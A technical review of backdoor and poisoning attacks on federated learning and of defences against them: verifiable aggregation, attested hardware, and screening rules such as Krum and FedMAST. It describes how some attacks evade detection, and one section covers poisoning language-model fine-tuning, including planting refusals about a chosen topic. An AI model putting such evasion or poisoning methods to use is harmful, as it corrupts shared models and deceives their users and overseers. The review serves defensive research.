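*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker who only poisons data has to use more poisoned data, which is easier to detect, and that the backdoor may still disappear over later rounds.

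Newer attacks are designed to persist after the malicious clients leave. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) removed the malicious clients after 400 rounds and continued training with honest ones. Two older backdoors gradually weakened, but the new one stayed highly effective, even though the server used a defence throughout. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked during a 100-round window, and the backdoor's success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds when the server used no defence. SPA ties the backdoor to features the model already uses for its ordinary task, so honest training is less likely to remove it.

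*DOPA* (2025) reports an attack success rate close to 100% throughout 2,000 rounds with a single malicious client, against several defences. These results come from the attacks' inventors, who chose the settings, but they show that further honest training will not reliably clean a suspect model. *STAIN-FL* (2026) found that a backdoor's success rate may settle at a lower level where the backdoor is still usable, so a stable rate does not mean that the backdoor has gone.

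### How often malicious clients take part

Many published attacks assume that malicious clients join every round, whereas a real server usually picks clients at random. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a federation of 100 clients, of which the server draws 10 per round. They calculate that an attacker would have to control at least 71 clients to have four or more in a round with 99% probability. This figure treats the draws as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. If the server draws ten different clients and K of the 100 are malicious, the probability is

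P(at least 4) = 1 − Σₓ₌₀³ C(K, x) · C(100 − K, 10 − x) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is 98.9% for K = 68 and 99.1% for K = 69, so the exact answer is 69. The argument survives the correction. An attacker with 10 of the 100 clients gets four or more into the same round only 0.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. That figure is correct for a single client, but an attacker who controls 10 clients has at least one of them selected in 67% of rounds, and in five consecutive rounds 13% of the time.

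Random selection offers little protection against an attack that needs only one round. In the running example, the chance that a single malicious client is never picked in 100 rounds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If 100 phones in a fleet of a million are malicious, a server that draws 100 phones per round will still pick a malicious one about ten times in 1,000 rounds. Random selection therefore helps mainly when a norm bound forces the attacker to take part often.

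### Tests under realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues built a testing framework, TFLlib, to find out how well known attacks work in more realistic federations. They identify three gaps between research and deployment:

- Attackers have too much power. Many studies let them control 20% to 50% of clients, join rounds at will or see honest clients' updates.
- Test conditions are too simple. Many studies use only easy image datasets and assume similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections.
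- Measurements are too narrow. Many studies report the attack success rate in the last round only, which hides fluctuations and damage to ordinary accuracy.

In TFLlib, the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random and uses plain federated averaging without a defence. Between 1% and 10% of the clients are malicious. In the realistic setting, clients have different mixtures of labels, some train less because their devices are slow, and some updates are lost because of poor connections. Chen and colleagues run up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets. They average the attack success rate over the last tenth of training and measure how much it fluctuates.

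| Dataset | Results in the realistic setting |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Several attacks still succeed often, but some fluctuate widely |
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | Some attacks with a competitive average fluctuate widely |
| AGNews and IMDB (news and film reviews) | Several attacks still succeed often; the stronger ones cost little ordinary accuracy |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | An attack that uses rare inputs works consistently; three others do much worse |
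| Purchase100 (shopping records) | One attack succeeds at a single share of malicious clients, where ordinary accuracy collapses; model replacement largely fails |

In the idealised setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. In the realistic setting, adding more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that the literature overstates the danger but that backdoors remain a real threat.

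Model replacement's poor performance needs careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues exclude enlarged updates from their realistic threat model because they say such updates visibly damage ordinary accuracy, and they do not state the scaling they used for each attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such damage. Model replacement gets its power from enlarging updates, so its failure here is not evidence that a server can safely accept updates of any length.

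The fourteen platforms in the same study all offer federated averaging, but their protections differ.

| Feature | Industrial platforms (9) | Academic platforms (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 7 | 5 |
| Secure aggregation | 4 | 3 |
| A named defence against poisoning | 2 | 1 |

Eleven of the fourteen platforms list no defence against poisoning. They may be less exposed than this suggests, because nine of them offer differential privacy, which usually includes a norm bound. The bound helps only if someone other than the malicious client enforces it. Several of the platforms are also research simulators, and an operator can add its own protections.

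### The dispute over the attacker's share

Shejwalkar and colleagues had made a similar case for untargeted poisoning five years earlier. An app like Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each to buy, and the attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the training software. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud.

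In one paper's simulations, plain averaging still produced usable models when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data or 0.01% poisoned their updates. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with poisoned updates. On shopping records, poisoned updates reduced it from 85.4% to 76.4%. For handwritten characters, the paper's introduction gives losses of 2 points for poisoned data and 10 for poisoned updates, but its results section gives about 5 and 2, respectively.

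Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust, but that seems too generous on this evidence. By their own account, a fall from 85% to 82% would matter commercially. They also score each run by its most accurate round, so a model that an attack ruins late in training keeps its earlier score. That scoring method suits an operator who saves old versions and notices the collapse. Their evidence for a norm bound is stronger, because accuracy fell by at most 1 point at the same shares of malicious clients. However, they did not test backdoors.

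In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) dispute the claim that plain averaging is safe enough. They argue that malware could infect many phones without the phones needing to communicate, which removes much of the cost and risk of running a botnet. In their attack, each malicious client works alone and uses the movement of the global model between rounds to judge how far it can deviate without standing out. In a simulation with 50,000 clients, where the server drew 500 per round, the attack cut accuracy under plain averaging from 71% to 10%. It also defeated eight of the nine defences they tried; the ninth relies on a small trusted dataset held by the server.

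These results assume that 20% of the clients, or 10,000 of the 50,000, are malicious. On handwritten digits, 5% was enough to break five defences, but that is fifty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning and 500 times their figure for poisoned updates. Mouri and colleagues did not test a plain norm bound. They show that attackers don't need to coordinate, but their only evidence that anyone could infect so many participants is ordinary malware.

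The plausible share of malicious clients depends on who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. In an open federation that doesn't, the share could be far higher than 0.1%. In the running example, 0.1% is a single client. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one compromised member is 10% of the clients and usually takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider that unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their systems. This is a judgement about institutions, and simulations cannot confirm it.

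### Poisoning the fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model that someone else has trained. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) says this is appealing because good examples of instructions and safe answers are expensive to collect in one place, and privacy rules often restrict collecting them. Research on the risks is still at an early stage, and *FedGraph* (October 2026) calls the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning underexplored.

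One attack makes a model refuse to discuss a topic the attacker chooses. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client had 500 training examples, 3% of them for safety, and between 1% and 20% of the clients were malicious. The malicious clients trained on refusals about the topic, and the global model learned to refuse too. Its safety scores remained high, though safety and helpfulness declined slightly when 20% of the clients were malicious. Refusals normally count as safe behaviour, so an evaluator who tests only for harmful answers could approve a model that withholds information on that topic.

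Poisoned examples can also reach the model through honest clients. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) summarises a study by Zhao and colleagues in which poisoning less than 10% of the training data, spread across honest clients, gave an attack success rate above 85%. Defences that look for malicious clients failed because every client was honest. Small contributions can suffice because averaging preserves a shift that all the updates share. If each of 100 updates moves 0.05 towards the backdoor, so does the average, which is five times as far as one malicious client could push it under a norm bound of 1.

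Clients can also corrupt the model without meaning to. *FedDetox* (2026) describes clients who don't know that their data contain hate speech or dangerous instructions from web pages and private chats. Fine-tuning treats these examples as correct answers, which weakens the model's earlier safety training and makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Untargeted attacks affect language models too, though the evidence is harder to interpret. *FedLNS* (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. As the share of malicious clients rose from 0% to 40%, perplexity increased by 28% under plain averaging and by 48% with a norm bound, which is consistent with such a bound offering limited protection against large groups of malicious clients. But even without an attack, the paper's proposed method had a perplexity of about 1,247, roughly as uncertain as a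 choice among 1,247 equally likely words. Results from such a weak model are a poor guide to how the same attack would affect a language model good enough to deploy.

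## Checking that the aggregation was carried out correctly

Unlike a malicious client, which can change only its own update, a malicious server can change the result directly. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a compromised server can give some clients extra weight, drop honest clients' updates or favour clients it is colluding with. The evaluator should therefore check that the global model is the one the protocol should have produced before testing it. An evaluator who can see the individual updates can recompute the average. Otherwise, the evaluator needs other evidence that every client trained the same model and that the server added up their updates correctly.

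### Whether every client received the same model

Pasquini and colleagues used doctored models to isolate one client's update. This is a case of what they call model inconsistency, in which the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. The attack works because each client computes its update from the parameters it receives, so the server can influence the update by choosing those parameters. In the running example, the server could send the true global model to one client and doctored models to the other 99, whose updates would then be zero. Adding more clients would only add more zeros to the sum. Even a perfect secure aggregation protocol would not prevent the attack, because it would still correctly sum the updates it was given.

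The 99 clients could notice that training had no effect and withhold their updates, leaving too few clients to complete the protocol. This defense does not work against a subtler version of the attack, in which the server suppresses only a few parameters in the other clients' models and reads the target's update for those parameters. In one test, Pasquini and colleagues needed only two parameters to tell whether the target had trained on a particular image, with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images.

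One remedy is for the clients to compare what they received before they send their updates:

1. Each client computes a hash of its parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes.
2. It signs the hash with its private key and sends it to the server.
3. The server forwards the signed hashes to all the clients in the round.
4. Each client checks the signatures and compares the hashes with its own. If any hash differs, the client leaves the round.

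The signatures are necessary because clients communicate only through the server, which could otherwise replace the hashes. Each client must therefore know the others' public keys in advance, for instance from a trusted certification authority. Comparing the hashes also adds an exchange of messages, during which phones have to stay online, although it can sometimes be combined with the exchanges that set up secure aggregation. With 32-byte hashes and 64-byte signatures, each client in the running example would download only about 9.5 kilobytes for the comparison, compared with 4 megabytes for the model.

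The other remedy, proposed by Pasquini and colleagues, needs no extra exchange. Each pair of clients computes its masks from the received parameters as well as the shared seed, so the masks cancel only if both clients received the same model. In the earlier three-client example, C shared the mask 854 with A and 529 with B. If C receives a different model, it might compute 112 and 640 instead.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
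|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +317 + 854 | 211 |
| B | 980 (that is, −20) | −317 + 529 | 192 |
| C | 20 | −112 − 640 | 268 |

The server now gets 671 instead of 40, and the leftover masks hide every client's value. This remedy also requires trustworthy public keys, and even a single-bit difference between two clients' models makes the sum wrong.

Signed hashes are more useful to an outside auditor, who can compare them with a hash of the global model recorded for that round. With masks tied to the parameters, the only evidence of a problem is an unusable sum, which a dishonest server can hide. Neither method stops the server from sending the same maliciously altered model to every client. Both are also unsuitable for asynchronous training, where clients legitimately work from different versions of the model. Pasquini and colleagues say that finding an efficient solution for that case is an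 open problem.

### Committing to an update

A verifier can use commitments to check the sum without seeing the updates. A commitment is a number that a client publishes so that it cannot change a value later, and the number does not reveal the value. Anyone can combine several commitments to check a sum.

In the simplest form of commitment, which Kasyap and colleagues use, each client raises a public number g to the power of its value and publishes the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the product of all the commitments should equal g raised to the announced sum. Recovering the exponent is infeasible if it could be almost anything, but an entry of an update rounded to 16 bits has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone can find the value by trying them all.

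A Pedersen commitment prevents such guessing by multiplying in a second public number, h, raised to a random power. Suppose g is 2, h is 3 and the modulus is 23, so exponents wrap around to 0 after 10. The clients commit to the values from the previous table, divided by 10 to keep the numbers small.

| Client | Value | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 2⁴ × 3⁵ → 1 |
| B | 9 (that is, −2) | 7 | 2⁹ × 3⁷ → 12 |
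| C | 2 | 1 | 2² × 3¹ → 12 |

B and C publish the same commitment although their values differ, so the commitment alone does not reveal either value. The server announces that the values add up to 4 and the random numbers to 2 (13 − 11). The verifier multiplies the commitments, 1 × 12 × 12, and gets a remainder of 6. The announced totals produce 2⁴ × 3², which also has a remainder of 6. If the server had announced 5 instead of 4, the remainder would have been 12. Real systems use numbers of around 256 bits, which make it infeasible to find another value that fits the same commitment.

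### Verifying a plain sum

Making a separate commitment for each of a million parameters uses a lot of computing resources. *VerifyNet* and *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues) introduced verifiable aggregation for federated learning around 2020, using homomorphic hashes, which are short digests of whole updates that combine into the digest of their sum. According to *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026), later schemes reduced the work by checking several rounds in one batch or using two servers, which must not collude.

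*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) uses a particularly simple digest. The clients share a secret key with one number per parameter. Each client multiplies its update by the key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a tag. Here is the calculation for both parameters of the three-client example, with the key (3, 7):

| | Update × examples | Tag |
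|---|---|---|
| A | (40, 20) | 260 |
| B | (−20, 60) | 360 |
| C | (20, −60) | −360 |
| Sum | (40, 20) | 260 |

A client that receives the sum (40, 20) computes 3 × 40 + 7 × 20 = 260, which matches the total of the tags. If the server had changed the sum to (41, 20), the client would get 263. A server that knew the key could cheat by announcing (47, 17), which also gives 260, so the check fails if any client reveals the key to the server too early.

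Verification can itself leak private data. *VerSA* examined an earlier scheme and recovered 98% of the clients' encrypted models within 21 hours. Pasquini and colleagues point out that verifying the aggregate achieves little if the server alone applies it, because the server can publish a correct aggregate and then distribute a different model. The clients or an auditor must also check that each new global model equals the previous one plus the verified aggregate.

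### Proving that outliers were excluded correctly

Many federations try to discard suspicious updates before averaging, rather than using a plain sum. A dishonest server could then exclude honest clients by calling them outliers. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol that proves the whole calculation was carried out correctly, including the exclusions.

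Each client scales its update to length 1. It then publishes a signed Pedersen commitment to each entry, and to the original length, on a bulletin board from which nobody can delete anything. It sends the actual numbers to the aggregator, the server that combines the updates. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction, drops the updates whose direction differs too much from it and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the numbers behind it. These proofs show that the aggregator measured the similarities and applied the threshold correctly, and that it averaged exactly the updates that passed.

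Divisions and square roots are costly to prove, so the protocol avoids them. With u for a client's scaled update, s for the reference direction and T for the threshold, a client passes if

(s · u)² ≥ T² · ‖s‖² and s · u ≥ 0

The second condition is necessary because squaring would otherwise let through an update that points the opposite way. The aggregator commits to a 1 for each client that passed and a 0 for each that failed, and multiplies each client's update by that number before summing. The public never learns which clients failed or how many, which also makes it harder for attackers to find the threshold by trial and error. The aggregator cannot leave out a client undetected, because the verifier builds the statement to be proved from all the signed submissions on the board.

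Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the exclusion rule on three datasets against six poisoning attacks, with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. Accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than under plain averaging without an attack. With an earlier method of theirs, whose steps are impractical to prove, accuracy was 1.8 points lower, so restricting the rule to provable steps reduced accuracy by about 0.9 points. With the median of each parameter, it was 2.8 points lower. None of the six attacks planted a backdoor, so these figures do not show that the rule would exclude one.

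With 100 clients and a million parameters, as in the running example, producing the proofs for one round would take an estimated 147 seconds on a large cloud machine, and verifying them would take 86 seconds. Over 500 rounds, that adds about 20 hours of proving and 12 of verification. The proving estimate may be too low, because it rises only from 108 to 147 seconds when the model becomes ten times larger, whereas the time measured in the paper for the main proofs grew in proportion to model size. At about 33 bytes per commitment, the clients would also post a total of 3.3 gigabytes in every round. This might be acceptable for a consortium of hospitals but not for a fleet of phones.

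The protocol's main weakness, which Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge, is that the aggregator sees every update in the clear. The proofs hide the updates from the public, but the aggregator could still try to reconstruct training data from them. A federation that uses secure aggregation to prevent this would have to give it up to adopt the protocol.

Kasyap and colleagues try to close that gap with several servers, at least one of which must be honest. The clients encrypt their updates so that decrypting anything requires all the servers. Without decrypting the updates, the servers calculate the distances between them, multiplied by a secret, random positive number. This multiplication preserves the order of the distances, so after decrypting the results the servers can see which updates are furthest from the rest without learning the true distances. If a check of the calculation fails,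 an honest server withholds its part of the decryption. However, the clients also publish simple commitments, against which anyone can test guesses about the updates. The encryption therefore protects an update only if its entries are hard to guess, and rounded entries are not hard to guess.

### Attested hardware

A server can run the aggregation on hardware that provides signed evidence of which program is running, instead of proving the calculation mathematically. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a processor and its memory that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federation for agriculture, explains how clients check the program through remote attestation. The hardware measures the state of the virtual machine, its boot settings and the program, then signs the result. The client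 compares this result with a reference hash of the published program. In Meta's analytics system, described in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), clients also complete the check before any data leave the device. The program can use any aggregation rule, including those that would take too much computation to prove cryptographically.

Google now trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026). Phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and all the training runs inside TEEs on Google's servers. The original idea of federated learning was that the data stay on the device, but in 2024 Google redefined it around the clients' control over who may process their data and how.

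Before uploading, a phone checks a public log for the key-management service's software and a policy listing the only programs allowed to process the data. The phone ties its encrypted data to that policy, and the key service releases the decryption key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running a listed program. The policy contains the full text of each program, so outside auditors can read it. Because the phones no longer train, the server does not send them a model during training, so model inconsistency cannot arise.

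The system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, ten times the size of the one in the running example. For a Japanese model, it collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them. The older system reached 8.5 million in 38 days. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. It matched the existing model on the main measures of typing, with a privacy budget one third the size.

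An auditor still cannot see everything that shaped the model, because the operator may load unpublished settings and private processing code while the program runs. Daly and colleagues argue that auditors can confirm the differential privacy guarantee anyway, by reading how the program uses what it loads. But an evaluator who wants to know exactly how Google produced the model would need those settings too.

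Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and design. Google's system builds on the design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which excludes physical tampering, processor flaws and side channels, such as the timing of operations, from the attacks the design must withstand. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) says that researchers regularly discover new side channels. The system it presents, which gathers statistics from phones, adds cryptographic secure aggregation so that even the TEE never handles one person's unencrypted data. This protects the data even if the hardware's protections fail, but the assurance that the server ran the right program still depends on attestation.

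| Method | Who can see an individual update | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tags with secure aggregation | Only the client | A key hidden from the server |
| Proofs of exclusion (Lesaignoux and colleagues) | The client and the aggregator | Cryptography and a complete public record of submissions |
| Encrypted exclusion (Kasyap and colleagues) | Only the client, if nobody can guess the entries | At least one honest server |
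| Attested hardware | The client and the program inside the TEE | The chip and the published program |

### Correct sums of dishonest updates

All these methods take the clients' submissions as given. In the running example, a malicious client can commit to an update of length 100 and replace the global model, and a plain sum will still pass verification. The exclusion proofs don't prevent this either, because the protocol restores the original length of every accepted update without clipping it, and the client reports that length. Other protocols make clients prove that their updates are within bounds, but a bounded update can still be malicious.

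The aggregator can also produce a correct proof when it excludes honest clients. In the three-client example, the scaled updates of B and C cancel, so the reference direction is the same as A's. A gets a similarity of 1, B gets 0.14 and C gets −0.14. At a threshold of 0.903, which Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests, the aggregator would prove that it had applied the threshold correctly in excluding B and C, although both had trained correctly.

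Hardware can constrain the clients further. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which is designed to run the clients' training inside TEEs as well, so that the server can reject updates from altered software. Google's system gets a similar benefit by training on its own servers, since phones upload only data and cannot invent an update. Either design limits an attacker to poisoning the data, which is usually the weaker attack. A phone can still upload fabricated text, however, and attestation does not stop the program from training on it.

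## Screening client updates before they are averaged

A correctly computed average can still contain a malicious client's update, so many federations examine the updates before combining them. The available methods depend on whether the server can see each client's update, only sums over groups of clients, or only encrypted values.

### Rules for individual updates

Suppose five clients send updates for a model with two parameters. Clients 1 to 4 are honest, though client 4 has unusual data. Client 5 is malicious and sends an update ten times as long as the others.

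| Client | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.0) | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| 5 | (−8, −6) | 10 |

The four honest updates average (0.45, 0.55). With client 5 included, the plain average is (−1.24, −0.76), which moves both parameters the wrong way. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas for the main alternatives to plain averaging.

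**Norm clipping** shortens every update Δ that exceeds the norm bound B and leaves its direction alone:

Δ → Δ · min(1, B / ‖Δ‖)

With B = 1, client 5's update shrinks to (−0.8, −0.6) and the average becomes (0.20, 0.32).

**The coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter. For the first parameter, the sorted values are −8, −0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so the median is 0.6. The second parameter also has a median of 0.6. The related trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

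**Krum** selects the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. If at most f of the n updates are malicious, the score of client i is

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ

and the lowest score wins. Here n = 5 and f = 1, so each client's score uses its two nearest neighbours.

| Client | Nearest neighbours | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 0.08 + 0.40 | 0.48 |
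| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.08 + 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.40 + 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 1.44 + 2.00 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 4 and 3 | 101 + 117 | 218 |

Krum returns client 1's update and discards the other three honest ones. Multi-Krum, a variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps three, it excludes client 4's update along with the attacker's.

**FLTrust** compares each update with a trusted one. The server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update g₀, then gives client i the weight

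Sᵢ = max(0, cos(Δᵢ, g₀))

The method rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the weighted average. If g₀ is (0.6, 0.8), the five weights are 0.96, 1, 0.6, 0.28 and 0, so client 5 has no influence. The evaluator of a federation often has no clean data resembling the clients'. Artificial inputs are a possible substitute, and FedFG screens updates with synthetic probes.

| Rule | Result | Distance from the honest average |
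|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1.24, −0.76) | 2.14 |
| Norm clipping at 1 | (0.20, 0.32) | 0.34 |
| Median | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | (0.27, 0.47) | 0.20 |
| Krum | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.35 |
| FLTrust | (0.63, 0.56) | 0.18 |

### Attacks that stay within the normal range

All these rules can handle an update that is ten times too long, but a careful attacker sends a less conspicuous one. If client 5 sends (0.9, 0.3), which lies between the updates of clients 1 and 3, its Krum score is 0.20, the second lowest, so Multi-Krum would accept client 5 and reject the honest clients 3 and 4.

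An update that close to the honest ones can do little harm in a model with two parameters, but it can do far more in a model with a million. In the running example, two perpendicular honest updates of length 1 are 1.41 apart. A malicious update of length 1 that is perpendicular to both is also 1.41 from each, so Krum's distance scores don't distinguish it from the honest ones.

The median has a similar weakness. In an attack called A Little Is Enough, which Zhang and colleagues include in their benchmark, the malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter. They all submit the mean shifted by z standard deviations, where z is just small enough that the median lands on their value. For 100 clients of which 20 are malicious, z is 0.29. An honest update changes each parameter by about 0.001, so the attackers shift each parameter by only 0.00029,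 well inside the normal range. Over a million parameters, these shifts move the median by a distance of 0.29. If updates were instead clipped to a norm of 1 and averaged, the same 20 clients could move the average by at most 0.2. The median therefore protects better than clipping does against a few extreme values, but not necessarily against a large coordinated group.

Attackers can do damage with an honest update. In the Mimic attack, the malicious clients all copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight. Inspecting updates one at a time cannot reveal this, because each copy is the same as the honest client's update.

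### Checking a client against its own history

FLDetector looks for clients whose updates don't follow from their earlier ones. The server predicts client k's update in round t as

Δ̂ₖ,ₜ = Δₖ,ₜ₋₁ + Hₜ · (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where w is the global model and Hₜ is an estimate, based on recent rounds, of how updates change as the model moves. Suppose a client's last update for one parameter was 0.30, the parameter has since moved by 0.10 and H is −2. The prediction is 0.10. An actual value of 0.12 is close to this, while −0.50 is suspicious. The server averages the distance between prediction and update over several rounds, sorts the clients into clusters and removes the cluster with the larger distances. It then restarts training without those clients.

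*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLDetector worked perfectly on two easy image datasets, even with noise added to the data. On FEMNIST, a set of characters from thousands of different writers, it missed every malicious client. Honest updates differ more from one another on FEMNIST, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

They also designed an attack specifically for FLDetector. A malicious client calculates the update that the server will predict for it, then adds a harmful deviation about as large as an honest client's usual prediction error. Under federated averaging, FLDetector missed all the malicious clients on three of four datasets and at least two thirds of them on the fourth, where it also removed 13% to 23% of the honest clients.

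Khan and colleagues consider FLDetector unsuitable for large fleets of phones because it needs a recent history for each client. In the running example, a client returns only about once in ten rounds, and the model changes considerably in between.

### FedMAST and combined signals

An attacker who knows which measurement the server uses can optimise against it. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, try to make this harder by combining many measurements in a method called FedMAST. It computes 22 features of every update, in five families:

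- Size: the length of the update and its distance from the round's average and from past updates.
- Direction: the angle between the update and the other clients' updates, or past ones.
- Layers: how much of the change falls in the last layers of the network.
- Shape: whether a few large values or a single pattern dominate the change.
- Agreement between layers: whether each layer, taken separately, resembles the same layer in other updates.

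FedMAST converts each feature x into a score that shows how unusual it is within the round:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the clients' values from their median. Suppose five updates have lengths 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0. The median is 1.0, the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 2.0, and the MAD is 0.1. The longest update has a MAD-based score of 13.5. Its ordinary standard score, based on the mean and standard deviation, is only 2.0, because the outlier inflates both.

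FedMAST then applies three tests to these scores. The first averages the scores of the two most unusual features in each family and keeps the highest average. The second combines the scores of paired features as √(z₁² + z₂²). It pairs features so that an attacker who suppresses one is likely to disturb the other; for example, an update that stays close to past ones overall may have to concentrate its changes in a late layer. The third compares the scores with those of previously accepted updates. For each test, FedMAST sets a threshold about three scaled MADs above the median client, and it normally rejects a client that exceeds at least two thresholds.

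A separate check tracks small deviations that persist. It measures how far the changes in the middle and late layers concentrate in a single pattern, keeps the sign of the deviation and updates a running score each time the client appears:

new score = 0.7 · old score + 0.3 · current deviation

Random deviations tend to cancel out in this score, but a client that always deviates in the same direction keeps a high score. The check starts after a client has appeared five times, which would take about 50 rounds in the running example.

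When a round looks suspicious, FedMAST also replaces the average of the accepted updates with their median. Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST on small photographs with 100 clients, and the server drew ten clients in each of 200 rounds. For each attack, they compared FedMAST with one or two defences chosen to suit that attack. The table gives attack success rates over the last 100 rounds and includes only the better of those defences.

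| Attack | How it hides | Malicious clients among the ten | Success against the other defence | Success against FedMAST | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain and Scale | Limits its distance from the global model | 1 | 85.7% | 2.6% | 16.3% |
| Neurotoxin | Changes parameters that honest clients rarely change | 1 | 94.4% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers | Changes only the layers the backdoor needs | 1 | 100.0% | 1.0% | 15.4% |
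| LGA | Aligns each layer with honest updates | 3 | 94.7% | 1.6% | 23.8% |
| DBA | Splits the trigger among clients | 4 | 89.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed | Coordinates disguised and decoy updates | 3 | 85.3% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%. These strong results came partly from falling back on the median, which FedMAST did in 98% of rounds during the LGA attack and in every round during DBA. In the main tests, FedMAST also had statistics from 50 earlier attack-free rounds. Without this history, it accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds, and the attack success rate rose to about 20% before FedMAST began rejecting them.

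Against LGA, FedMAST relied almost entirely on its running score, which flagged 89% of the malicious updates. Each of its three main tests flagged less than 2%. With the score switched off, the attack succeeded 24% of the time. When five of the ten clients were malicious, LGA's success rate reached 14% in the final round even with the complete method.

Subramanian and colleagues then built an attack, CovertLayers, to evade FedMAST. The attacker trains a few models on its own data to estimate what honest updates look like. The attacker then mixes the malicious layers with honest ones, adds noise to the other layers so that the change looks more spread out, turns the whole update slightly towards the honest direction and adjusts its length. If these steps weaken the backdoor too much, the attacker relaxes them. CovertLayers succeeded 26% of the time against the best of the other defences and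 1% against FedMAST, which rejected every malicious update and 14.7% of the honest ones.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CovertLayers barely suppressed the signals it was meant to suppress. Two of FedMAST's main tests flagged every CovertLayers update, and the third flagged 99.8%. A better test would combine CovertLayers with an attempt to keep the running score low, or let malicious clients return under new identities. Subramanian and colleagues leave both to future work.

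### Screening sums over groups

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot apply any of these rules to individual updates, but it can compare the sums of groups of updates. *SAFELearning* assigns clients to random groups in each round, and neither the clients nor the server can tell who is in which group. The server compares the groups' sums and leaves out any group whose sum is abnormal. To protect privacy, it sees only the leading digits of each sum, for example 0.07 instead of 0.0731.

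Random assignment makes it difficult for attackers to coordinate. If they could spread themselves evenly across the groups, they would distort all the sums equally and no group would stand out. With ten attackers among 100 clients in ten groups of ten, the probability of exactly one attacker in every group is 10¹⁰ / C(100, 10), or 0.06%. In tests on small photographs, *SAFELearning* reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in most cases when the share of attackers was low.

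Group size is a compromise between detection and privacy. The table shows this for the running example, assuming that honest updates have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The third column shows how long one malicious update must be to double the length of its group's sum. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio of the earlier test for whether a suspected update is part of a sum, so a lower number means better privacy.

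| Clients per group | Normal length of the sum | Malicious length that doubles it | Honest updates lost with the group | Signal-to-noise ratio for a suspected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4 | 500 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 9 | 333 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19 | 229 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 49 | 143 |

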